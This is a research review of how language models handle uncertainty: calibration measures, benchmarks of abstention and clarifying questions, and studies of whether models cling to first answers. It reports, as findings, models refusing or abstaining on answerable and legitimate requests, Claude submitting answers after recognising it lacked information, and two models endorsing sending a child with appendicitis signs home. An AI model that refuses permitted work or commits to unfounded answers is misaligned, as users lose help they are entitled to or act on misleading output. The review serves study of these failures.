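If a model has information that its answer ignores, the gap may also appear in how certain it claims to be. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Suppose a model gives ten answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Error in confidence |
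|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 30 points too high |
| 50% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 30 points too low |

To calculate the expected calibration error, we group answers by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In this example it is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also report a calibration gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70% here, so the gap is zero because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

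Their main measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the ten answers score 0.29. A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating its actual confidence, but the score also depends on how much the model knows. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.21.

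### Token probability, stated confidence and hedging

A model's certainty can mean the probability it computes for its next token, the confidence it states when asked ("80%"), or the hedging in its prose ("probably"). The user normally sees only the last two. Token probability also depends on wording, so a model that consistently picks the same baseball team may still split its probability between "San Francisco" and "the baseball Giants".

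A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities often disagree. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better.

In the best-known early work on calibration, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models check their own answers and measured the probability of tokens such as "True" or "IK" (for "I know"), as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes. They found that models could give well-calibrated estimates when prompted in the right way. In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI reported that the pretrained model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions,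 and that post-training made the match worse.

The difference between the two kinds of reward may explain this. Pretraining's penalty of −log p is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 60% of people who ask about the Giants mean baseball, this penalty favors a probability of 0.6 for the baseball answer. Under binary grading, a model that gives the baseball answer 60% of the time and the football answer otherwise scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a model that always gives the baseball answer scores 0.6. Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore pushes the token probability toward 1, although the real uncertainty hasn't changed. A very high token probability after such training doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the other reading.

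### Results in 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models released up to early 2026 on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25%.

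Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is clear evidence of miscalibration, because no perfectly calibrated model can have an expected score above 0.25. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%. The comparison with random guessing can mislead, since the calibrated model that always states 70% would also score worse than random guessing.

Some questions had answers that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models generally stated about 25% confidence in their answers to these questions, and the better models guessed right more often than that. The models can therefore report their ignorance when it is obvious from the question.

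Other tests measure what a model does when it is uncertain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores models from −100 to 100 on 6,000 factual questions. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, led by Claude Opus 4.1 with 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the test with 44.

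Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Its score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Claude gets more questions right (68%), but its score implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right (its "hallucination rate"), which together with its score implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini therefore leads only if a wrong answer subtracts more than about half of what a right answer adds.

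Claude's wrong answers aren't necessarily a fault, because when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, it is worth answering at 60% confidence. Nor does a low hallucination rate necessarily show that a model is good. The lowest rate on the original test, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model can reach 1% by declining to answer nearly all the questions it doesn't know the answer to, along with many that it does.

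Developers also report fewer invented answers. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model does markedly better on hallucination than Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. A drop like this could come from more knowledge, more abstention or both.

This progress may not carry over to unclear requests. Artificial Analysis designed its questions to be unambiguous, so a model can only fail them by not knowing the answer.

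### Calibrated but premature, hedged but settled

Suppose 100 people ask when the Giants last won a title, and 60 of them mean the baseball team. A model that gives everyone the baseball answer and adds "I'm 60% sure" has a calibration error of zero. But it still gives 40 people an answer about the wrong team, and asking which team they meant would have served users better. The stated 60% may not help them much, because they could take it as doubt about the year rather than the team.

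A model can hedge without addressing the ambiguity in a question. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's 2023 operating income, which was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. A model might reply that the figure was "roughly $62.87 billion, though I may be mistaken and companies sometimes revise their accounts". These hedges concern the accuracy of the number, which is correct for the segment, and don't tell the user that the company-wide figure is about $16 billion lower.

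The probability that a model gives the answer the user wanted is the probability that it interprets the question correctly, multiplied by the probability that its answer is correct under that interpretation. If those are 60% and 99%, the result is about 59%. The model's stated confidence may be 99%, which would be the correct figure on a test of clear questions.

Calibration on ambiguous questions also depends on which reading the answer key uses. Wang, Kwok and colleagues graded the same GPT-4o answers twice. The answers were right 37.0% of the time under the reading a non-expert would assume and 12.1% of the time under the reading the user intended. A model that stated 37% confidence on every question would have been calibrated under the first reading and 25 points overconfident under the second.

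### Whether models detect the ambiguity they ignore

Researchers can use a probe, a simple classifier like the one Bottman and Oblomkov fitted to a model's internal activity, to check whether the model detected an ambiguity. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested probes on three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activity while it processed the question, before it generated a reply. The probes distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy, and in some cases most of the information they needed was in a single neuron.

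The probes may have detected only how specific the wording was. The clear questions contained details such as a time or place that the ambiguous ones lacked, so a neuron that responds to dates could distinguish many of them. *AmbiSteer* (2026) helps check this because it reports probe accuracy at every layer of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. On one dataset, accuracy was already 89% at the first layer, which suggests that superficial cues were enough. On the other, it rose from 64% at the first layer to 80% at the 22nd, and was 77% on new examples. There, the model's processing seems to have made the ambiguity easier to detect.

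Zhang, Duan and colleagues also changed the activity of the relevant neurons while the models processed ambiguous questions they had previously answered directly. The models shifted toward abstaining, so the neurons can affect the response. But the researchers had chosen the direction of the change by comparing ambiguous questions that made a model abstain with clear ones, so they may have strengthened a tendency to abstain rather than a representation of ambiguity.

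Asking a model outright whether something is ambiguous is less reliable. In *Trick or Neat* (2025), Gemma appeared to recognize one kind of ambiguous sentence better than other models, but it answered "yes" to almost everything.

A related experiment tests whether a model uses the information it represents internally. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, found that probes could detect whether such a hidden requirement applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied internal activity from a prompt that stated the requirement into a run where it was only implied. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, it made almost no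 difference, which suggests that this model can represent the requirement without using it. The requirement in these puzzles has one correct interpretation, so the results apply to ambiguous prompts only by analogy.

*FinInteract* tests the behaviour of agents that could search company filings and ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. Most of them asked about the right kind of ambiguity more than 80% of the time, but their answers were still usually wrong. GPT-5 got 20.2% right when it had to find the intended reading itself and 95.4% when the researchers supplied it. These models had identified the ambiguity and asked about it, so their failures aren't simply premature closure. Wang, Kwok and colleagues conclude that models fail to turn a clarified intention into the right answer. Part of the difficulty may be that a typical question had four or five plausible readings, which a single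 yes or no can't settle. Yet forcing GPT-5 to ask four times lowered its accuracy to 1.5%.

Models probably detect some of the ambiguities they ignore, which is consistent with the reasoning models that mentioned missing information early in their working and then assumed a value for it. But a detectable signal of ambiguity isn't enough to show that a clarifying question is worth asking. If one question in six were ambiguous and a model could detect this with 93% accuracy, about a quarter of the questions it flagged would be clear. A model with a noisier signal might be right to ignore it when the stakes are low. These experiments also don't compare a model before and after a reward was applied, so they can't establish whether training caused it to disregard the signal.

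### Needless caution

Training a model to abstain can make it too cautious. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) tests an earlier method, R-Tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions it knows and express uncertainty about the rest. An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B on fill-in-the-blank facts, where its accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.5%. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, which the model had not trained on, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on science exam questions. They counted any answer marked "unsure" as an abstention, so the model may still have known many of the answers. Their own method, which rewards the model when its confidence matches how consistently it answers, kept TriviaQA accuracy at 61.7%.

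The result is also relevant to the premise that training effects spread, because a habit learned on one kind of question transferred to others, where it produced too little commitment. This makes it more plausible that a habit of answering could spread in the same way, though it doesn't show that it does.

Larger models can have the same problem. In a test by Bang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but declined 56.8% of the questions that had answers. Refusing safe requests is a separate fault. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

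Prompts that encourage caution can have a similar drawback. Li and colleagues told models to list preconditions, or to reason step by step, before answering their car-wash puzzles. Accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points on average when a hidden requirement applied, but the models became far more likely to give the cautious answer when the requirement didn't apply. The general prompt that Kirichenko and colleagues used caused few unnecessary abstentions, so prompts that encourage caution don't always have this drawback.

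### How users react to doubt

Developers can turn users' ratings into training rewards. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 US participants 18 questions with AI replies. Some replies were correct, some were false, and for most participants two or four were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

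Satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. A short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals. With four refusals, the increase to 1.4 was not statistically reliable. Refusing also didn't lead participants to rate the system's other answers as more accurate.

A reward model trained on these ratings would tend to score a false answer above a refusal. This is a more direct reason to expect pressure toward answering than the argument about single-turn labels, but it concerns refusals, not clarifying questions. The questions all had known answers, so participants had reason to be dissatisfied with a refusal. They also faced no consequences from a false answer, and someone who had acted on one might rate it very differently.

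Hedged answers may fare better than refusals. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it. They also cite research in which people did not necessarily react badly to uncertain human advisers. Lower reliance is useful when the answer is doubtful, but a reward based on users' trust would still discourage hedging.

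The participants also completed a six-item questionnaire on their need for closure. Those with high scores gave more negative ratings overall to systems that refused, and they distinguished less sharply between true and false answers. Users' wish for definite answers could therefore influence a model's training through their ratings. But the gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was almost the same for participants with low and high scores (1.96 and 1.93 points), so most of the dislike of refusals in this experiment had some other cause.

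## How often current models settle an ambiguity without asking

Models released in 2025 and 2026 often answer an unclear request without asking what it means. How often they do this depends heavily on the kind of request and on what the prompt says about asking or abstaining.

### Vague medical questions

Between November 2025 and April 2026, Handler and colleagues gave five models three kinds of medical test. The first used exam questions from two collections, one American and one African, with the correct option removed from half the questions. The second used 861 conversations from HealthBench, which grades health advice against physicians' criteria. The third used 191 adversarial requests that physicians designed to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model committed to an answer when it should have held back.

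| Model | Exam questions with no right option | HealthBench conversations | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64–68% | 21% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81–82% | 25% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 73–75% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53–55% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74–78% | 45% | 91% |

The prompt for the exam questions explicitly allowed the models to abstain. The prompt for the other two tests asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which may have discouraged the models from asking questions.

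The HealthBench rates look low partly because 250 of the 861 conversations contained enough context for a direct answer, which therefore could not count as premature. Excluding those conversations raises the average from 30% to about 42%. The rates ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1 on the 181 vague questions with no obvious danger, and from 5% to 36% on the 180 vague questions that might have been urgent.

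The gap between the two groups may partly reflect the scoring, which used a different rule for each. Replies to low-risk questions counted as premature if they didn't ask for clarification, and replies to urgent questions if they didn't direct the patient to appropriate care. A model that never asked for clarification but sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would fail on the low-risk questions and pass on the urgent ones. A fairer comparison would count clarifying questions in both groups.

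Some of the direct answers to low-risk questions may also have been reasonable, since a wrong guess about something like dry skin does little harm.

Handler and colleagues also tried a safety prompt on the exam questions, instructing models to abstain unless they were highly confident and adding that withholding judgment was always safer than guessing. The average rate at which models answered questions with no right option fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on the American questions, but it also got fewer of the answerable questions right. The other four models could have abstained more often with little loss of accuracy, since theirs fell by only about one point on the answerable questions.

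The safety prompt had less effect on the HealthBench conversations, where the rates fell by 4 to 8 points. There, the prompt told models to express uncertainty when they lacked information, but did not tell them to ask for it. On the adversarial requests, the rates fell by 9 to 20 points, but every model still gave unsafe or premature guidance more than half the time.

### Whether the medical tests measure the same thing

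Handler and colleagues conclude that the models have a broad tendency to answer when they should stop, but the models' rankings varied across tests. The five models ranked in the same order on both exam collections. However, Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst on the exam questions and the best on the adversarial requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on the exam questions and fourth on HealthBench. If differences in a broad tendency explained the results, a model that did badly on one test should usually do badly on the others.

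The five models' rankings on the exam questions correlate at 0.2 with their rankings on HealthBench and −0.1 with those on the adversarial requests, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. These results give little reason to treat the three rates as measurements of a single trait. However, five models are too few to rule out a common cause. All five might also share the tendency to a similar degree, in which case their rankings would reflect other differences.

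The tests also differ in what they measure. A wrong exam answer may be a plain mistake, and the model has nobody to ask. The adversarial requests often test obedience more than the handling of ambiguity. One was a request for notes to send a five-year-old home with antibiotics, although the child had a fever, three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen and several classic signs of appendicitis. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 endorsed the plan under both prompts. The evidence pointed clearly to appendicitis, so the models failed by going along with a dangerous instruction.

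The vague HealthBench questions are therefore the most relevant to premature closure under ambiguity. But their results depend on a language model's judgment of each reply, and the main judge, GPT-5.4, also had the lowest HealthBench rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was a second judge, and agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was 0.685 out of 1.

### Ambiguous social situations

Someone who asks what another person meant may have no more information to give, whereas a patient can usually supply a missing symptom. Yuan and colleagues wrote 24 prompts asking what someone else meant, covering dating, teachers, work and friendship, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. In one, a woman laughed at everything the user said all evening but left without mentioning another meeting. Gemini responded that there was a strong possibility she was interested.

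The instructions described the situation as ambiguous, so missing the ambiguity is unlikely to explain the models' firm answers. But the instructions also requested help interpreting the situation and did not mention abstaining.

The best way to separate this behaviour from sycophancy is to compare prompts in which users described their own situation with prompts in which they described someone else's. The models gave advice that assumed one reading in 32 of 36 replies to first-person prompts and 31 of 36 replies to third-person ones. If they had mainly been trying to please the user, they should have committed less often when the user was not involved. The user's involvement may have affected which conclusion they reached. The models built on the user's suspicion in 13 replies to first-person prompts and 7 replies to third-person ones, and replaced it with a different firm account in 3 and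 6 replies respectively, but these samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

The headline count of 9 open-ended replies out of 72 is less reliable. Yuan and colleagues describe those 9 as free of every form of closure they looked for, but by their counts for each model, at most 3 replies could have avoided both advice based on one reading and cautious wording around a single conclusion. Nine is also the number of replies without such advice, so the headline count probably depends mostly on how the coder judged advice. One author did all the coding, with no formal check against a second coder.

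Far fewer replies, 29 (40%), met the narrower criterion of settling on a single account of what had happened. The study is good evidence that three older models often treated an open social question as settled, but not of how often models do so in general.

### When the conversation can continue

Some newer tests include a simulated user who answers the model's questions, so asking can help the model. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built one called AskBench by taking 400 questions on mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning and removing details or making them vague. If the model asks for a missing detail, the simulated user supplies it. The model must answer by its third turn.

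Only 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, and 11.8% of GPT-4.1's, came after the model had obtained every missing detail. This measure is strict, since an answer failed if even one detail was still missing, and the questions in a sample that Zhao and colleagues checked had an average of 3.7 missing details.

Another test used tasks from IN3, an older collection of vague and clear instructions, and counted any clarifying question. Gemini asked on 12% of the vague tasks and GPT-4.1 on 18%, compared with 65% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. All three answered every clear task without asking. The percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so they probably come from just 17 vague tasks, of which Gemini asked about two. In a stricter version with only two turns, Gemini's rate rose to 71% and GPT-4.1's to 65%, so a modest change in set-up can have a large effect. AskBench also has an optional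 prompt line inviting the model to ask questions.

Programming suits this kind of test because running the code shows whether the model understood the request. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. One of the resulting requests was to output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The prompt told the model to ask a question if it found an ambiguity and otherwise to write the code.

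The problems called for an average of 1.65 questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29, GPT-5 averaged 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 1.54. Letting Claude reason at length before replying reduced its average to 0.24. The low rates can't be due to a lack of permission to ask, but the models may not have noticed that anything was missing.

Some of the questions that models were expected to ask were unnecessary, which makes the shortage of questions look larger than it is. One problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes one card. The researchers deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has a card to remove, but this follows from the remaining numbers, so a careful programmer would have no reason to ask. The model's code failed because it started with an empty stack, contrary to the instructions.

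*CONTRA* (2026) used the same benchmark with agents built on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. It reports that methods often miss necessary questions when they leave the model to decide whether to ask. Its own method, which looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does, performed better with every agent tested.

### Gaps that appear during the work

In longer tasks, an agent may discover that information is missing only after it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 such tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. One query has to count "quick" pit stops in motor races, but the database doesn't define "quick". Each task contains three to five such gaps, and an agent must resolve all of them to complete it. The agents had a tool for asking a simulated human questions.

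| Model | Database gaps it asked about | Software gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 35% |

When these models were given all the information at the start and three attempts at each task, they completed 67% to 91% of the tasks. When they had to ask for the information, they completed 1% to 39%. They had the technical skill for most of the tasks, and the tasks were designed to make guessing almost useless, so asking clearly had a higher expected value.

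The models did not always fail for the same reason. Trinh and colleagues found that the GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. In 45% of the cases in one category of Claude's failures, Claude explicitly recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. Those cases are closer to closure-seeking, because a failure to detect the problem can't explain them. However, Claude may have submitted an answer only because the set-up called for one.

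An early chance to ask would not have been enough. Claude asked about 61% of the database gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

### When the instructions require questions

The newest models do much better when their instructions require them to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent had to clarify the important details with a simulated client before writing any code. The researchers then asked it what the client wanted, and scores ranged from 72% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 87.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 84%.

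The conversations also improved the finished software. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without talking to the client, 49% after asking questions and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. These results show that the models can ask useful questions, but they don't show how often the models would ask without being instructed to.

Older models also benefited from such an instruction. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to ask questions before starting specialist writing tasks. It scored higher than when it wrote straight away, even though they found that models not trained to ask questions often asked narrow or generic ones.

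### Too many questions, or the wrong ones

Models can also ask more questions than is useful. In the test by Fang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22 questions per problem, more than the 1.65 needed, and many of its questions missed the important gaps.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied the same problem in software bug reports. Removing details reduced a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. When GPT-5 wrote questions for a simulated user and the agent received the replies, the rate rose to 36.8%. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per report, but a small model trained to ask more selectively achieved the same result with 3.0. Success often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, partly because the extra replies added irrelevant information.

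GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per task when told to write questions and 0.70 when it could choose between asking and coding. The tasks differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that GPT-5 has no fixed tendency to avoid asking questions and that instructions strongly affect how many it asks.

In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, only 26% to 57% of the models' questions concerned a real gap. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked no question about 65% of the gaps, and 74% of the questions it asked were irrelevant. Poor judgment about what matters could explain both results, whereas a bias toward answering could explain only the failure to ask. However, the simulated human treated any question outside a fixed list as irrelevant, so it may have rejected some sensible questions.

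Direct answers are often good enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57% of the AskBench questions correctly but obtained all the missing details in only about 12% of cases, so it must have answered correctly without some of them in at least 44% of cases. Many of the details were evidently unnecessary or easy to guess. Asking for all of them would have improved a model's measured coverage but wasted some users' time.

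### Agents in everyday use

Only data from real use, not tests, can show how often agents ask when people give them work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

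This pattern fits an agent that asks more when it is less certain. But complex tasks also offer more opportunities to ask, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may also increase how often it asks.

Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude also stopped to ask for test results, passwords or permission to act. When users interrupted Claude, 32% of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Some of these may have been cases where Claude should have asked, but users also correct mistakes that no question would have prevented.

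Users' behaviour suggests that they don't always want to be consulted. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may prefer to correct a wrong assumption when they see it, which is often easy in programming because people can test the code and undo changes.

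Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. The field data are consistent with this training having some success, but they don't include how many requests were unclear. Claude could therefore stop to ask often and still settle most ambiguities by guessing.

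## Whether models hold on to their first answer

A premature guess does less harm if the model drops it as soon as later information counts against it. A model that freezes on its first answer, as people with a strong need for closure do, would revise it less than the new information warrants, because it had already answered.

### Hiding a model's own answer

Freezing is easier to isolate in language models than in people, because an experimenter can remove a model's first answer from the conversation but can't make a person forget theirs. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank, and the prompt stated how often the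 adviser was right, from 50% to 100%. In half the conditions, the model could see its first answer when it made its final choice, and in the other half "xx" replaced that answer.

Gemma 3 12B switched answers in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When advice opposed the first answer, the model switched in 39.2% of trials with that answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden.

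Keeping an answer is sensible when the advice is blank, so these rates don't prove that the model held on to its answers too strongly. Its confidence, which the researchers measured from token probabilities, is better evidence. With blank advice, final confidence matched initial confidence almost exactly when the model's first answer was hidden, but was 21 points too high when that answer was visible. The visible answer contained no information that the model hadn't already used to produce it.

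The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. Simple copying doesn't explain it. The researchers tested this with a very easy task, picking the even number out of two. When they replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, the model switched away from it in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its own answer.

So far this resembles freezing, but the model also reacted too strongly to opposing advice. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

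(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

a fall of 17 points. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence by 2.6 times as much as the rule requires, on average. With the answer visible, the figure was still 2.0 after the researchers had allowed for the boost from seeing it. Agreeing advice had roughly the right effect.

By the same rule, a model should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than its own first answer. In a two-way choice, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin flip and should not change the model's answer. Yet when its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched on such advice if its initial confidence was below 77%. With advisers who were right 60% and 70% of the time, it usually switched if its confidence was below 92% and 96%, when the correct thresholds were 60% and 70%.

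In an ordinary conversation, a model can see its earlier answer and the user may disagree with it. Under those conditions, the two errors largely cancelled, leaving Gemma's confidence about 9 points too high. Kumaran and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and o1-preview kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. The models therefore do favor their own answers, but not because they discount contrary evidence.

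### Details that arrive later

Users often supply a new detail without pointing out that it makes the earlier answer wrong. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user asks how long it will take Jay to prepare for a snowball fight. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which suggests three hours. Then the user adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, which makes the answer five hours.

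The 15 models scored an average of 39% lower in these conversations than when they received the whole original instruction at once. When they received all the reworded pieces in a single message, they scored about 95% as high as with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

In the mathematics and programming tasks, models averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Early attempts led to lower scores even though the simulation let models keep trying until there were no more details to reveal. But the researchers did not control when a model answered, and some problems may both lead models to answer early and be harder to get right.

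Another of their experiments is more informative. GPT-4o scored 90.9 on four of the tasks when one message contained all the pieces, but 76.6 when a message restating every piece came at the end of a gradual conversation. The final message supplied the same information in both cases, so the earlier conversation evidently lowered the score by about 14 points.

Leftovers from earlier attempts may be part of the reason. Even correct programs were 27% longer after a gradual conversation than after a complete instruction. But *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) found that successive answers became shorter in models that take images as well as text. In its text conditions, accuracy rose from 34% on the first attempt to 51% on the sixth, then fell to 26% by the tenth. The initial rise is the opposite of what holding on to the first answer would produce.

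The results of the summarizing task in Laban and colleagues' study are also hard to explain by freezing. The user introduced new documents at each turn, and by the eighth turn 20% of the models' citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% to those from the second or third. A model that had frozen should have neglected the latest documents, but the models neglected the middle ones instead.

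Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. The drop was about 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19 for GPT-4o, so the problem has shrunk but not gone away. To test directly whether a model's own replies caused the drop, they replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages and had the model write its final answer again.

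On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, deleting earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. The average score across all tasks rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average drop. Deleting the replies removes useful work as well as bad assumptions. Scores rose by 22 points on a task that involved calling software functions and fell by 13 on programming. Replacing the replies with filler of the same length had nearly the same effect, so the benefit did not come from shortening the conversation. Some of these changes in outcome may be due to chance, since only 43 of 60 selected edits gave the same kind of result in three runs.

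Li and colleagues also replaced single replies in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Replacing a reply helped at 32% of the positions tested, made no difference at 58% and did harm at 11%. Early replies were only slightly more harmful than later ones. If the models had mainly kept to their first answer, the first replies should have been much more harmful.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users intend and what models take them to mean. A model that has misunderstood the request will give a bad final answer even if it readily revises its earlier answers.

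### Answers that settle before they appear

A model can also settle on an answer partway through a single response, before it writes the answer down. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One task was to say whether the sum of four numbers is even, in a five-line response that ended with the verdict. Before each new token, they calculated

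δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P is the probability the model would give to each verdict if it had to state one at that point. They counted the model as committed from the moment its eventual answer led by at least 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, provided that the lead never changed hands before the verdict appeared.

The answer stabilized an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the task and wording. The verdict came after about 37 to 54 tokens, so the answer was already settled for a good part of the visible response.

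The model's early commitment here isn't premature closure, because the question already contained all four numbers and waiting would have brought no new evidence. All 96 answers to the basic version were also correct. Someone who does the sum in their head likewise knows the answer before writing it down. The measure can't be used to distinguish premature answers from well-founded ones, because it tracks the model's eventual answer, right or wrong. On a harder task, the model also committed early in eight of its wrong answers.

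A model can also seize on an early answer without freezing on it, at least in toy systems. Saito (2025), in *NRR-Core*, trained two very small classifiers to decide whether "bank" meant a financial institution or a riverbank. After an uninformative sentence such as "The bank is solid", one was close to undecided, as Saito had designed it to be, and the other was nearly certain. When the next sentence mentioned an investor or ducks, both chose the right meaning every time, even though the second classifier had settled far too early.

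Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, examined whether models reason worse when they settle on an answer early. They cut off a model's written reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer immediately each time. If agreement with the final answer rose steadily as more of the reasoning was included, the reasoning had probably contributed to that answer. Otherwise, they classed the response as prematurely confident.

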